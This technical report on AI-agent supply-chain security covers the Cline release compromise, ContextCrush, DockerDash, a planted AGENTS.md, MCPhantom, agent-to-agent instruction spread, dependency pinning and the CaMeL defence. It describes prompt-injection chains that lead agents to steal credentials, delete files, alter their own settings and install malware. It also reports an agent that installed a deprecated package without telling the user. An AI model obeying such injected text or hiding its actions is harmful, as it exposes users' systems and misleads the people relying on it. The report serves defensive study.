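The failures in the second row match a trace left by Cacheract, a tool that Khan had written and released to demonstrate cache poisoning. Khan thought the issue bot was the most obvious way in but could not be sure. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also says that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. The chain is still the most likely explanation, because the dates fit well and no source proposes another route. The least certain step is the connection between the account `glthub-actions` and the person who published the release three weeks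 later, which Bargury infers from the sequence of events.

### The token that Cline forgot to cancel

Cline had a week in which it could have prevented the release. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) explains that the team replaced its credentials after the disclosure but deleted the wrong npm token. The team then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. When Khan passed on the anonymous email, Cline replied that it had cancelled everything. A month later, an incomplete change of credentials at Aqua Security let attackers into Trivy.

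At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish Cline 2.3.0 on npm. The program itself was byte-for-byte identical to version 2.2.3, and the only addition was a script that ran during installation and installed the newest release of OpenClaw, the agent whose skill marketplace had just filled up with malware.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes. Someone had published it by hand from an individual's account, without the signed record that links a package to its source code and build. Cline released a clean version, 2.4.0, at 19:23. By then users had downloaded the bad one about 4,000 times. The attack did not affect the editor extension, which Cline says has five million installs.

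The companies that looked at the release disagree about how dangerous it was. Likhith considers OpenClaw a serious implant because it can run commands, read credentials and keep running in the background after a restart. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), rates the impact as low because the installation did not start that background service. Plate's point is more specific and answers most of Likhith's concern. Likhith also mentions a critical flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but a script that fetched the newest release in mid-February should have received a later version. Bargury suspects that the attacker was a bug hunter who wanted to prove a point. The attacker could just as easily have used the same token to publish a password stealer, which the 4,000 downloads would have delivered.

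Users who had pinned an earlier version kept it, and the incident was over in less time than a two-day wait before accepting new releases. Plate advises publishers to turn off ordinary tokens after adopting trusted publishing, because a stolen token may otherwise still work. Cline has since done this and also stopped using the shared cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials.

Khan recommended keeping an issue bot but restricting it to reading files and a few necessary GitHub commands. Cline removed its bots. Rizwan concludes that a model with shell access and untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". This is slightly too strong, since the attacker still has to get the model to follow the injected instructions. But Khan succeeded in every attempt, which suggests that the model, Claude Opus 4.5, did little to prevent the attack.

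### Documentation, image labels and a downloaded file

Cline's maintainers had set up the bot to read text from strangers. In three other cases, the text came through a channel that a developer might reasonably consider reference material or part of their own project.

| Case | Hostile text | Who could write it | Permission that made it harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCrush | Custom rules attached to a library's documentation | Anyone with a GitHub account | The coding agent's access to files and the network |
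| DockerDash | A label in a container image | Anyone who could publish an image | Tools that used the user's Docker privileges without asking |
| Planted AGENTS.md | An instruction file in the Downloads folder | A website that the user visited | The agent's power to change its settings and install packages |

ContextCrush was a flaw in Context7, an MCP server from Upstash that gives coding agents such as Cursor current documentation for software libraries. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* explains that anyone who registered a library could add custom rules, which were meant to help an AI assistant interpret the documentation. Context7 delivered these rules to the agent exactly as submitted. In Noma's test, the rules told the agent to find files that commonly hold passwords, send their contents to the attacker's repository and then delete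 local files as a "cleanup".

The test installed nothing, but an attacker could have used the same method to instruct an agent that can run commands to install a package. Pinning the Context7 program would not have helped, because the rules were stored on Upstash's platform, where an attacker could add them at any time.

A library's rating on Context7 may not show whether it is safe. In *Quality and Safety in Context7*, an engineer's description of the service, Shannon says that a repository's trust score draws on signals such as stars, followers and the age of the account. Noma warns that attackers can manipulate such signals, as happened with the likes for the fake Privacy Filter on Hugging Face. A library can also get a "verified" mark because its owner has claimed it, so an attacker could get one for their own library. Shannon describes a more relevant defence, a two-stage filter that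 looks for prompt injection in documentation and skills.

Upstash fixed the flaw on 23 February 2026, five days after disclosure, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited it. Noma called it critical, while VulnCheck scored it 6.4 out of 10, or medium. VulnCheck's score rates the damage to Context7 itself as none and the damage to connected systems as high. "Critical" better describes the harm to a developer whose files an agent has deleted. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-75130* (2026) shows that the flaw entered the public catalogue only on 18 August, so a team relying on that catalogue would have learned of it six months after disclosure.

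DockerDash used an even less conspicuous place, the labels that anyone building a Docker image can attach to it, such as a version or a contact address. Docker's assistant, Ask Gordon, read these labels when a user asked about an image. According to The Hacker News (2026), Gordon could treat an instruction in a label as part of its task and forward it to Docker's MCP gateway, which ran the matching tool without further checks.

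A cautious user who asked Gordon about an unfamiliar image before running it would have set off the attack.

What the attacker could do depended on Gordon's permissions. In the cloud and on the command line, the attacker could run commands. In the desktop application, where Gordon had only read access, the attacker could still collect details of the user's containers, folders and network and send them out. Docker's fix, released in version 4.50.0 in November 2025, makes Gordon ask the user before it runs a tool. TechNadu's *DockerDash Ask Gordon AI Vulnerability Exposes Supply Chain Risks* reports that the fix also blocks image addresses supplied by the user, which closes one way of sending data out.

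Noma demonstrated both of these flaws and reported no victims. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a third case, in which the company Forever Security found a file on a customer's computer. The file was called AGENTS.md, the usual name for a project's instructions to coding agents. It contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install `function-color`, a malicious npm package from a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. Forever's software blocked the installation. Nobody knows how the file got there, but a website can save a text file to the Downloads folder without a click, and operating systems don't ask for approval before a program reads it.

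Codex follows such a file only in a folder it trusts, and it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. In Forever's tests, most of which used a harmless substitute for the malware, Codex changed its own settings and then ran the package in more than 90% of attempts. The settings applied to the whole computer, so every later session in any project would run the attacker's command, even if the user had deleted the file.

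The attack relied partly on the file's length. Codex refused a short request to install the package but complied when the request was inside 13 kilobytes of ordinary engineering guidelines. Forever's researchers found Claude Code much harder to fool. They needed a different attack, which succeeded about half the time in getting it to send its traffic, including the user's login token, through their server. The two rates measure different attacks, so they can't be used to compare the products.

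### MCPhantom and package names from a model's memory

An agent can also choose a bad package even when nobody has planted any text. In November 2026 the security company Glow published a study of real coding sessions in which agents had installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers. Its research group, Glow Labs, called the pattern MCPhantom. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports that in 98% of these sessions the agent appears to have taken the package's name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the package by name.

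In one example, the agent was asked to set up a GitHub MCP server. It chose an old one that Anthropic had published as a reference example instead of the one GitHub maintains. The old server's repository has been archived since May 2025 and carries a notice that no security updates will follow.

Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an abandoned server had turned up, so the 98% does not mean that agents usually pick abandoned servers. The percentage would be the same whether 100 such sessions came from 200 requests to set up a server or from 10,000. The sample would leave out any sessions, possibly thousands, in which agents correctly recalled the name of a current server. Because the study had no comparison group, the figure also does not show that looking up a name works better than remembering it.

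The sample can show where the name came from in sessions where something had gone wrong. In nearly all of them, users had not typed the old name themselves, so the model's choice is the thing to check. If users had typed it, a warning to them might have been enough. The training-data explanation is an inference. Glow Labs worked from transcripts, which show that neither the user nor a search supplied the name, and training data is the obvious remaining source. The pattern occurred with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so it is not specific to one product.

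Glow Labs found four serious vulnerabilities in the old servers, the worst in one that lets an agent operate a web browser. An attacker can use prompt injection to make that server start any program on the machine, and the host treats the command as part of the web browsing the user approved. The maintainers closed the report because the server is no longer supported. Glow Labs knows of no attack that has used the flaw, but npm has recorded more than 17.3 million downloads of the abandoned packages since July 2025.

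A model may propose a server that was abandoned after the model was trained, or a plausible package name that belongs to somebody other than the service's owner. When `postmark-mcp` was on npm, an agent that tried the obvious name for Postmark's server would have found the impostor's package. Somebody therefore has to check the proposed name against an outside source before the agent installs anything. The best source is usually the service's own documentation, which should link to its current server.

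A program outside the model has to enforce this comparison, because an agent told to make it may ignore the result. Nadav Cohen, a researcher at Glow, described a session in which the agent looked the package up on npm and received a deprecation notice, which means the package's owners advise against using it. The agent installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. Many agents can already run such a program before each command, and it could refuse deprecated packages or allow only one approved server for each service. Cohen recommends this, though Glow is a security company and may profit from the advice.

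Pinning gives no protection here, because the pinned version of an abandoned server keeps its flaws. The owners can't easily withdraw the server either. npm lets them remove an established package only if it has a single owner, no other public package depends on it, and its weekly downloads are below 300. The old GitHub server has six owners and had 185,239 downloads in one week.

### Instructions passed from one agent to another

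An agent that reads a hostile instruction may also pass it on. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL reported laboratory tests of text designed to spread this way, according to *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), a Russian press report. They used a simulation of six agents working on code and a chain of agents modelled on OpenClaw. Each agent had its own sandbox but kept two files between sessions, MEMORY.md and SOUL.md, whose contents went straight into its system prompt. One planted instruction was to download and run an unknown installation script.

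Of the attempts to pass an instruction on, 88% went through SOUL.md, and 55% of those infected the next agent. Attempts through ordinary working files succeeded only about 17% of the time. This fits the results for altered chat templates, where an instruction in the system message also had great authority. The researchers then passed each of four practical instructions along a chain 20 times, deleting everything except SOUL.md at each stage. All four survived, and some became more infectious.

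Adding one paragraph to the system prompt to warn agents about such text almost stopped the spread. The researchers revised the instructions they were trying to spread for 15 rounds against Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of more than 150 versions infected more than one agent in the chain. However, they tested this on only one model, and a real attacker could keep trying for longer. Agents with a specific job and a queue of tasks also spread the instructions less than agents with an empty SOUL.md.

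In October 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported similar weaknesses in working software. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, a Russian trade-press report, lists systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7, the database company Weaviate, and the French and US governments. In these attacks, one agent reads a hostile instruction in some content and passes it to the next agent as an ordinary task. The second agent might have refused the same instruction from a stranger, but it trusts requests from inside the organisation. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) notes that such an attack is hard to spot because each agent appears to be working normally.

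The most serious flaw was in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, with a severity of 8 out of 10. An attacker could change a parameter to make the tool send a web request to an address that redirected it to a service inside the company's network. The tool didn't properly check where the redirect led. A flaw in Rapid7's software scored only 2.7. Both companies have fixed the flaws. The two reports describe demonstrations by a researcher, and neither names a victim.

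Mohiuddin calls this kind of attack "protocol pivoting" because the instruction enters through one communication protocol and exploits the trust built into another. Markus Vervier, of the security company X41 D-Sec, replies that it is essentially prompt injection. Vervier is right about the cause, because the first agent obeys text that it should have treated as information, regardless of the second agent. Google's flaw is also a familiar kind, which web developers called server-side request forgery long before agents could exploit it.

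Mohiuddin's term is still useful to people who test such systems. A company might check each agent separately, find that each rejects hostile requests from outsiders, and miss the request that arrives from a colleague's agent. The Cline attack exploited a similar weakness with only one agent, since the release process trusted a cache that the issue bot could write to. But the problem Mohiuddin names doesn't require a new kind of defence. Google repaired its tool by limiting the network addresses it may contact, and that limit applies whether the request began with a user, another agent or a hostile web page.

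## What pinning and signing protect, tested on five MCP servers

Users who had pinned an earlier version avoided the malicious releases of LiteLLM, Cline and `postmark-mcp`. But a version number in an MCP server's launch command may fix only one of the dozens of packages it installs. In November 2026 the network security company Corelight reported that an MCP server on one administrator's workstation had run with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although nobody had edited the configuration, which named a fixed release of the server.

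James Lagermann, Corelight's director of technical alliances, found the changes in the company's own lab, according to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, a library for login tokens and the MCP library. These were apparently ordinary updates, but a malicious one could have done serious damage because the workstation's servers had access to 11 network management systems, including the firewall, and connected to them over 1,600 times in one week.

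### Why the launcher did not use the lock file

The AI assistants on the workstation started their servers with `uvx`, which downloads and runs a Python package, much as `npx` does for JavaScript. `uvx` is part of uv, Astral's package manager. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes how `uvx` also fetched the malicious LiteLLM release in March.

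A Python package can declare ranges of acceptable versions for its dependencies, and a lock file kept with the source code can give the exact versions. The project's developers install from the lock file with commands such as `uv sync`. But `uvx` always runs a program in isolation from the project, according to Astral's documentation on tools, so it uses the declared ranges. Within those ranges, uv tries by default to use the newest version of each package, according to Astral's *Resolution*.

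The server's developers had supplied a lock file with hashes, and the user had specified an exact release, but the launcher still selected about 60 other packages again each time it built the environment. Narrower version ranges would not have solved the problem. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* points out that attackers on npm in September 2025 published their malware as patch releases, the smallest kind of update, which even a narrow range accepts.

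The launcher keeps a copy of the environment in a cache and reuses it at each start until somebody clears or refreshes the cache. The assistant started one server 162 times in a week, mostly from the cache. The cache still held 19 builds of the same release and commit, about one every two days. Help Net Security does not explain what triggered the rebuilds.

Other users have noticed such changes when something broke. In August 2025, a server for the programming language Lean stopped working because `uvx` had updated its dependencies, and Lean community (2025) records that the developer then required one exact version of the MCP library. A year later, version 2.0 of that library removed a module that existing servers used. Zuplo's *ModuleNotFoundError* explains that servers without an upper limit on the library's version crashed at start-up, sometimes because of a requirement set by an indirect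 dependency. A malicious update would be harder to notice because its author would try to keep the server working.

Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry at every launch, at every installation, or whenever somebody built a container image. The risks differ, because a container image stays the same until somebody rebuilds it, whereas a server that fetches its dependencies at every launch may change several times a day. The sample was also not random. Lagermann says that every administrator he has talked to used at least one server with this problem, but he does not say how many administrators that was.

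Common advice on pinning overlooks a package's dependencies. In *Pin your MCP server versions*, Chi tells users to add a version number to the package name, or a hash to a Docker image's name, and calls this "the entire fix". This is sound for the Docker image, which already contains its dependencies, but Corelight's results show that it is incomplete for `uvx`.

### Five frozen servers

Corelight then froze five servers so that their dependencies could not change:

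1. It pinned each server to a commit.
2. It installed the server once, from a lock file with hashes.
3. It had the assistant start the installed program directly, without `uvx`.
4. It turned off update checks.

Over the next two weeks the assistants started the five servers 457 times, and each time the list of installed packages matched the list from installation day. This confirms that nothing else on the machine was updating the packages, but not that the files were intact, because an intruder could alter a package's code without changing its name or version.

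Users can get part of this protection with less work. They can install the server with `uv tool install`, which keeps the environment until somebody upgrades or removes it, and `uvx` will then use the installed copy by default. They can also set a cut-off date with `UV_EXCLUDE_NEWER`, an environment variable that Willison describes, so that `uvx` chooses the newest versions available on that date. They can put the variable in the server's configuration entry, as the Lean users did with a similar setting. But the date does not apply to packages fetched from Git, and `uvx` does not check the files against previously recorded hashes.

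Freezing a server can leave it with outdated packages. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were older than the versions `uvx` would have fetched that day, and some of these affected security. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025), a study of Java packages, calls a pin stale when a newer version exists, and warns that developers with stale pins can miss fixes for known flaws. Astral notes that uv does not treat a lock file as outdated when new versions appear, so somebody has to remember to update it.

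Lagermann runs a nightly vulnerability check on the servers he maintains and updates any affected server the next morning. This works only for flaws that somebody has listed. Help Net Security reports that the four serious flaws Glow Labs found in abandoned MCP servers had no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Tools that check a project's dependency files also miss servers that `npx` starts, because those files do not list them.

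### The chance of fetching a bad release

Frequent rebuilding makes it more likely that a machine fetches a malicious release before a registry removes it. In June 2026, for example, a worm on PyPI hit packages with MCP-related names and searched for the keys of AI coding assistants. A simple model gives a rough estimate of the risk.

Suppose a machine rebuilds a server's environment at random times, at an average rate r, and a malicious version of one dependency is available for a time w. Suppose also that the declared range accepts the malicious version. The chance of at least one rebuild during the attack is then

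1 − exp(−rw)

Corelight's rate was about one rebuild every two days, so r = 0.5 per day. The March attack on LiteLLM gives two values for w: the company's estimate of 40 minutes, and the 5 hours and 21 minutes that it told users to check. The second row below assumes that all 162 weekly starts fetched the dependencies again, as some of the servers in Corelight's survey would.

| Rebuilds | Attack of 40 minutes | Attack of 5 hours 21 minutes |
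|---|---|---|
| One every two days | 1.4% | 10.5% |
| 162 a week | 47% | 99.4% |

An organisation with 100 workstations like the one in the first row, all rebuilding independently, would have a 75% chance that at least one fetched the malicious version within 40 minutes, even though the risk to each is only 1.4%. That 1.4% assumes rebuilds are spread evenly over the day, but an assistant starts its servers when somebody is working. If all the rebuilds fell within the same eight hours, and the attack did too, the risk to each workstation would rise to about 4%. For an attack in the middle of the night, it would fall to almost zero.

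### Waiting before accepting new releases

A waiting period makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age. Astral calls this a dependency cooldown, and uv users can set it to a period such as "1 week". The Python Packaging Authority added a similar option to pip, Python's standard installer, in version 26.1 (PyPA's *Announcement*). Three days after releasing version 0.31 of his own program, LLM, Willison (2026) asked pip for a version at least four days old and received 0.30.

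With a waiting period of d, the installer can fetch a malicious release only after it has been available for longer than d. The w in the formula becomes w − d, or zero if the registry removes the release before the wait is over. A one-day wait therefore reduces every percentage in the table to zero, but it does much less against a slow attack. With one rebuild every two days and a malicious version that stays available for eight days, as `postmark-mcp` did, the chance of fetching it is 98% without a wait, 97% with a one-day wait and 39% with a seven-day wait.

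The method depends on somebody else finding the malware during the wait. This does not always require a victim, because security companies scan new packages automatically and flagged both the LiteLLM and the Cline releases within minutes. But if the malware stays inactive for two weeks, or if nobody examines the package because few people use it, the wait may end before anyone notices a problem.

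A waiting period also delays security fixes, because the installer cannot distinguish them from malicious releases. A team with a one-week wait would have used the flawed version of diffusers for another week after Hugging Face repaired it, while attackers could study the published fix. uv lets users exempt a single package from the wait so they can install a fix immediately, but somebody has to notice the fix and trust it. It is reasonable to wait about a week before installing ordinary updates and have a person approve exceptions for fixes to known vulnerabilities.

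### What each check confirms

Publishers and users can combine several checks, each of which compares something different.

| Check | What a match confirms | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Commit hash | The source code is the version that somebody chose | The dependencies, or a package built from other code |
| Lock file with hashes | Each package file is the one that the lock file records | A package that was already malicious when somebody created the lock file |
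| Publisher's signature | Somebody with the publisher's key signed the file | The publisher's intentions, or who holds the key |
| Build record | A certain build process made the file from a certain source | The source itself, or control of the build process |

Docker says it ties each local server in its catalogue of MCP servers to one Git commit hash and builds the server's image from that commit, so an attacker who later changes the repository does not change what Docker builds. But the commit hash applies only to the server's own source code. Corelight's pinned server kept the same commit through all 19 builds while its dependencies changed.

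A lock file with hashes extends the check to the dependencies. Semgrep's *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool* says the file should record hashes as well as version numbers because some registries let a publisher change what a version contains. Similarly, a PyPI release can consist of several files, such as one for each operating system, and until July 2026 somebody with a stolen publishing credential could add a new file to a release that was years old. An installer might have chosen that file even if the user had pinned the version. PyPI now rejects additions to releases older than 14 days. Willison quotes Seth Larson of PyPI, who knows of no attack that used this method. A lock file with hashes would have blocked the added file, and so would uv's waiting period, because it runs from the date each file was uploaded rather than the date of the release.

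People are unlikely to review a lock file line by line. The one Willison generated for two Python programs was 519 lines long. A lock file is still useful after an attack, as a record of the versions in use.

A hash can be used to check only one version, so users need a new hash from a trustworthy source for each update. If the publisher instead signs each release with a private key and gives users the matching public key, they can use that same key to check every later version. But an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker may be able to offer it in place of the current one.

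A build record lists the source code and build process that produced a file. It can reveal a package that somebody uploaded by hand, as happened with Cline, but only if a program compares the record with what it should contain. The malicious LiteLLM release in October had valid signatures, but the repository name in its build record had an extra hyphen. A valid signature is evidence of who published the file, or at least of who controlled the publisher's key or release process, but it doesn't show that the file is safe.

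Support for these checks is uneven even among publishers that take them seriously. In *Where Apollo MCP Server Stands on the OWASP MCP Top 10*, Lawrence (2026) assesses her own company's server. Apollo publishes build records for its container images and signs its macOS program. It advises Linux and Windows users to build the server themselves from a pinned commit if they do not use the containers.

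### Signed models and verified names

Publishers can sign models too. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group under the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs a list of the hashes. The user's program recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. This check protects the user even if an intruder controls the registry's download servers, provided the user got the public key, or the signer's identity, from somewhere else.

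Model signing doesn't suit the way many people get GGUF files. A volunteer who makes a smaller copy of a model changes its contents, so the original company's signature no longer matches. The volunteer can sign the copy, but users then have to decide whether to trust the volunteer. Mir2k could also have signed its models, and the signatures would have correctly identified Mir2k as the publisher. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue, but it is unclear how many publishers on Hugging Face sign theirs or how many users check the signatures.

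The Model Context Protocol project's official registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, instead ties the first part of a server's name to an account or a web domain. Publishers have to log in to the GitHub account whose username they want to use, or show that they control the company domain, for example by adding a record to its settings. The package must also contain the server's registry name, which stops people from listing somebody else's package as their own.

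These checks would stop a stranger from listing a server under Postmark's domain, but not from listing a `postmark-mcp` under their own GitHub name. Users still have to read the first part of the name and know what it should be. The fake Privacy Filter on Hugging Face relied on people overlooking that part. A domain can also expire and pass to a new owner, as an author name on Hugging Face can.

The registry links to packages hosted on npm, PyPI or another site, so it checks the publisher and not the code. Organisations can add their own review. Help Net Security's *ToolHive* (2026) describes Stacklok's open-source platform, whose registry works with the official registry's interface, signs servers and verifies where they came from. An administrator chooses which servers the team may use. Docker's catalogue separates verified publishers from community contributors.

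*OCI Images as MCP Packaging*, Stacklok's presentation to MCP developers, recommends hashes and signatures to protect against servers that change after approval, but notes that packaging does not protect users from malicious packages with identical names.

### Asking again when a tool description changes

A host can catch a changed description, like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration, by storing a hash of the tool's full definition, including its name, description and input schema. It recomputes the hash each time the server lists its tools and, if the hash has changed, withholds the tool from the model until someone approves the new definition.

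The small tool mcpseal adds this check to existing applications. It runs between the client and the server, blocks any definition whose hash has changed, and shows the old and new descriptions side by side. A user can judge a changed sentence more easily than a whole description. (The tool's own quick-start instructions launch it through `uvx` without a version number.)

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed building a stronger version into the protocol. Under their Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), the tool's provider signs each definition, which also includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs. The client then follows these steps:

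1. It checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
2. If the user has not seen the tool before, it asks for approval.
3. If the version number is higher than the approved one, it asks again.
4. If the version number is the same but the hash is different, it warns that the content has changed and asks again.
5. After approval, it stores the version, the hash and the permissions.

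To deal with old releases that still have valid signatures, a client that receives an older version can allow it, warn the user or block it. The signature also prevents one provider from imitating another. Bhatt and colleagues call such imitation tool poisoning, but the term can also mean hidden instructions, and ETDI does little against those. The publisher of the addition tool could have signed its description, and users would have seen a valid signature on a text containing a request for their SSH key.

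Bhatt and colleagues published a prototype, and they support ETDI with a security analysis rather than tests with users or attackers. They expect difficulties with key management, extra work for developers and adoption, which requires support from both tool providers and applications. They also worry about how often users would have to approve changes.

That worry is justified, since Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission prompts, according to Zuplo's *Anthropic Just Made the Case for MCP Gateways* (2026). Those prompts were about the agent's actions, not changed descriptions, and most of the actions were probably harmless, so the figure does not measure how many attacks users would approve. But it suggests that a prompt after every corrected spelling mistake would soon stop being useful. Some servers also have legitimate reasons to change their tools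 during a session or offer different tools to different accounts, which would trigger more prompts. An organisation can reduce the burden by having one person review each change and distribute the approved hash to everybody else.

### When somebody else runs the server

Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the danger of changes after approval with a tool called Daily Wallpaper, which fetches new pictures for the user's desktop. Weeks after the user approves it, the provider changes the server's code so that the tool also searches the Documents folder for financial files and uploads them. The tool's name and version stay the same.

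Hashing the definition would not detect this change, because the description can stay the same too. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the server's API contract, which lists the requests the server accepts and what it returns. The hash would reveal a new parameter or a new type of response. But the provider can change what the code does with a request without changing the contract, and a dishonest provider can keep supplying the old hash.

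Users also cannot hash the code of a remote server, because they never receive it. Remote servers may be common, since OX Security found that publishers controlled the infrastructure of 67% of the MCP servers it counted.

Suppose the operator of a remote email server adds the line from `postmark-mcp` that copies every message. None of the checks reports a problem, because the server's web address, tool names and descriptions stay the same. The operator may even have published signed source code, but customers cannot tell whether the server is running it.

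Some scanners record a remote server's TLS certificate, which identifies the server when a client makes a secure connection. For example, eyebrow, a small tool that looks for changes in MCP servers and skills, hashes local ones but records the certificate for remote addresses. A changed certificate might mean somebody has taken over the address, but operators also routinely replace certificates before they expire. An unchanged certificate shows only that the client has reached a machine with the same certificate, and gives no information about the software on it.

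A company that needs the code not to change therefore has to run the server itself. Otherwise it relies on the operator's honesty and security, much as it does with any online service, but it can limit any damage by giving the server as little access as possible.

### Government guidance in 2026

On 1 May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which makes more than 100 recommendations. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the agencies count untested third-party software among the design risks and advise organisations to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks.

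The US National Security Agency (NSA) followed on 20 May with an information sheet on MCP. According to *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments* (Jamison, 2026), the agency asks organisations to examine MCP systems with extra care before using them in production. It still considers authentication and input checks essential, but warns that agents choose tools as they work and often trust other components without checking them. In the NSA's view, organisations have to address these weaknesses across the whole system rather than one endpoint at a time.

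## CaMeL, an agent design that keeps untrusted text from choosing actions

An MCP server can pass every check on its hash and signature and still return a stranger's message that contains an instruction. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed CaMeL, an agent design that tries to make such instructions harmless without recognising them. The agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, and an ordinary program then carries out only that plan.

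### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL extends the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. One language model plans the work and never sees untrusted content, while another reads the untrusted content and has no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, the program that runs the plan. The parts work together in this way, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026):

1. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
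2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools that it names.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a fixed format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their records.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call.

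CaMeL stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable that the planning model never reads, so an instruction in the answer cannot change the plan.

### Sending Bob a document

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) reproduces an example from the original paper. The user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The planning model can write the whole program from this request. The program finds the notes, has the quarantined model extract the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.

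Now suppose that an attacker can edit the notes.

| Text planted in the notes | Result |
|---|---|
| An instruction to forward the user's mailbox | Nothing happens, because the quarantined model has no tools and the program has no forwarding step |
| The attacker's address in place of Bob's | The program tries to send the document to the attacker, and the policy decides |
| The name of a different document | The program fetches the wrong document, and the policy decides whether Bob may have it |

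Dual LLM alone would send the email to the false address, since sending an email is part of the plan. CaMeL can enforce a policy that requires a trusted recipient. The address came from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted and either refuses to send the email or asks the user.

The interpreter would treat Bob's real address in the same way, because it tracks where a value came from but not whether it is true. If an administrator has marked the notes as trusted, perhaps because only colleagues can edit them, the attacker's address passes. It also passes if the user approves it without looking closely. And if Bob may read both documents, a reader policy would not block the wrong one.

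*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a harder case, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it specifies, but an attacker has replaced the file with a different payment request. A system that tracks where data came from can either block every payment based on a file, including genuine ones, or let the false one through. Debenedetti and colleagues excluded this case from the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop.

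A vaguer request gives the attacker even more influence over what the agent does. In one of Garby and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for each available tool, so the file's text could determine which one ran. This let an attack succeed when the policies were switched off. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on other defences also succeeded much more often when the user named no action and deferred to the content.

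### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark that Fogel and colleagues used for their altered chat templates, contains 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals in four settings. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" it. According to Garby and colleagues, two attacks succeeded in the original evaluation. One was the false payment file. In the other, the agent quoted a hostile hotel review word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted the quotation as a successful attack.

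Other researchers have since rerun CaMeL while testing their own designs. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the released code and ran it on the whole benchmark, and *AgentSys* (2026) tested it with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Garby and colleagues used GPT-5.2 on the 16 banking tasks, with three attempts at each.

| Test of CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
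| *AgentSys*, GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% | 0% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |

The security results are consistent, but CaMeL fails to complete many legitimate tasks. *AgentSys* reports that the same model completed more than twice as many tasks without a defence as with CaMeL. These tests all come from researchers promoting rival designs, and the banking figures have wide margins of error because they cover so few tasks. Still, Garby and colleagues saw the same drop with a second model when they switched the policies on, from 34 completed attempts out of 48 to 18.

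In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking tests, the attacker needed a tool call or file read that would not normally appear in a program written for the user's task. Planning in advance usually defeats these attacks without any policy. In the other 47, the plan already contains the action the attacker wants, such as a payment, and only a policy can block the wrong recipient.

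The policies also reduce the number of tasks an agent can complete, because many ordinary tasks require actions the policies forbid. Garby and colleagues cite a similar result for TypeGuard, another system that tracks the origin of data. On 21 Slack tasks, TypeGuard completed 15 without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 with them.

Planning in advance also lowers the completion rate, but less so with better models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on maintenance tasks for industrial equipment, with several agents working together. Ilia Shumailov, who helped design CaMeL, is one of the researchers. CaMeL without policies lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the failures happened because the agent discovered partway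 through that it needed a step its program didn't include, whereas an ordinary agent can add steps as it works.

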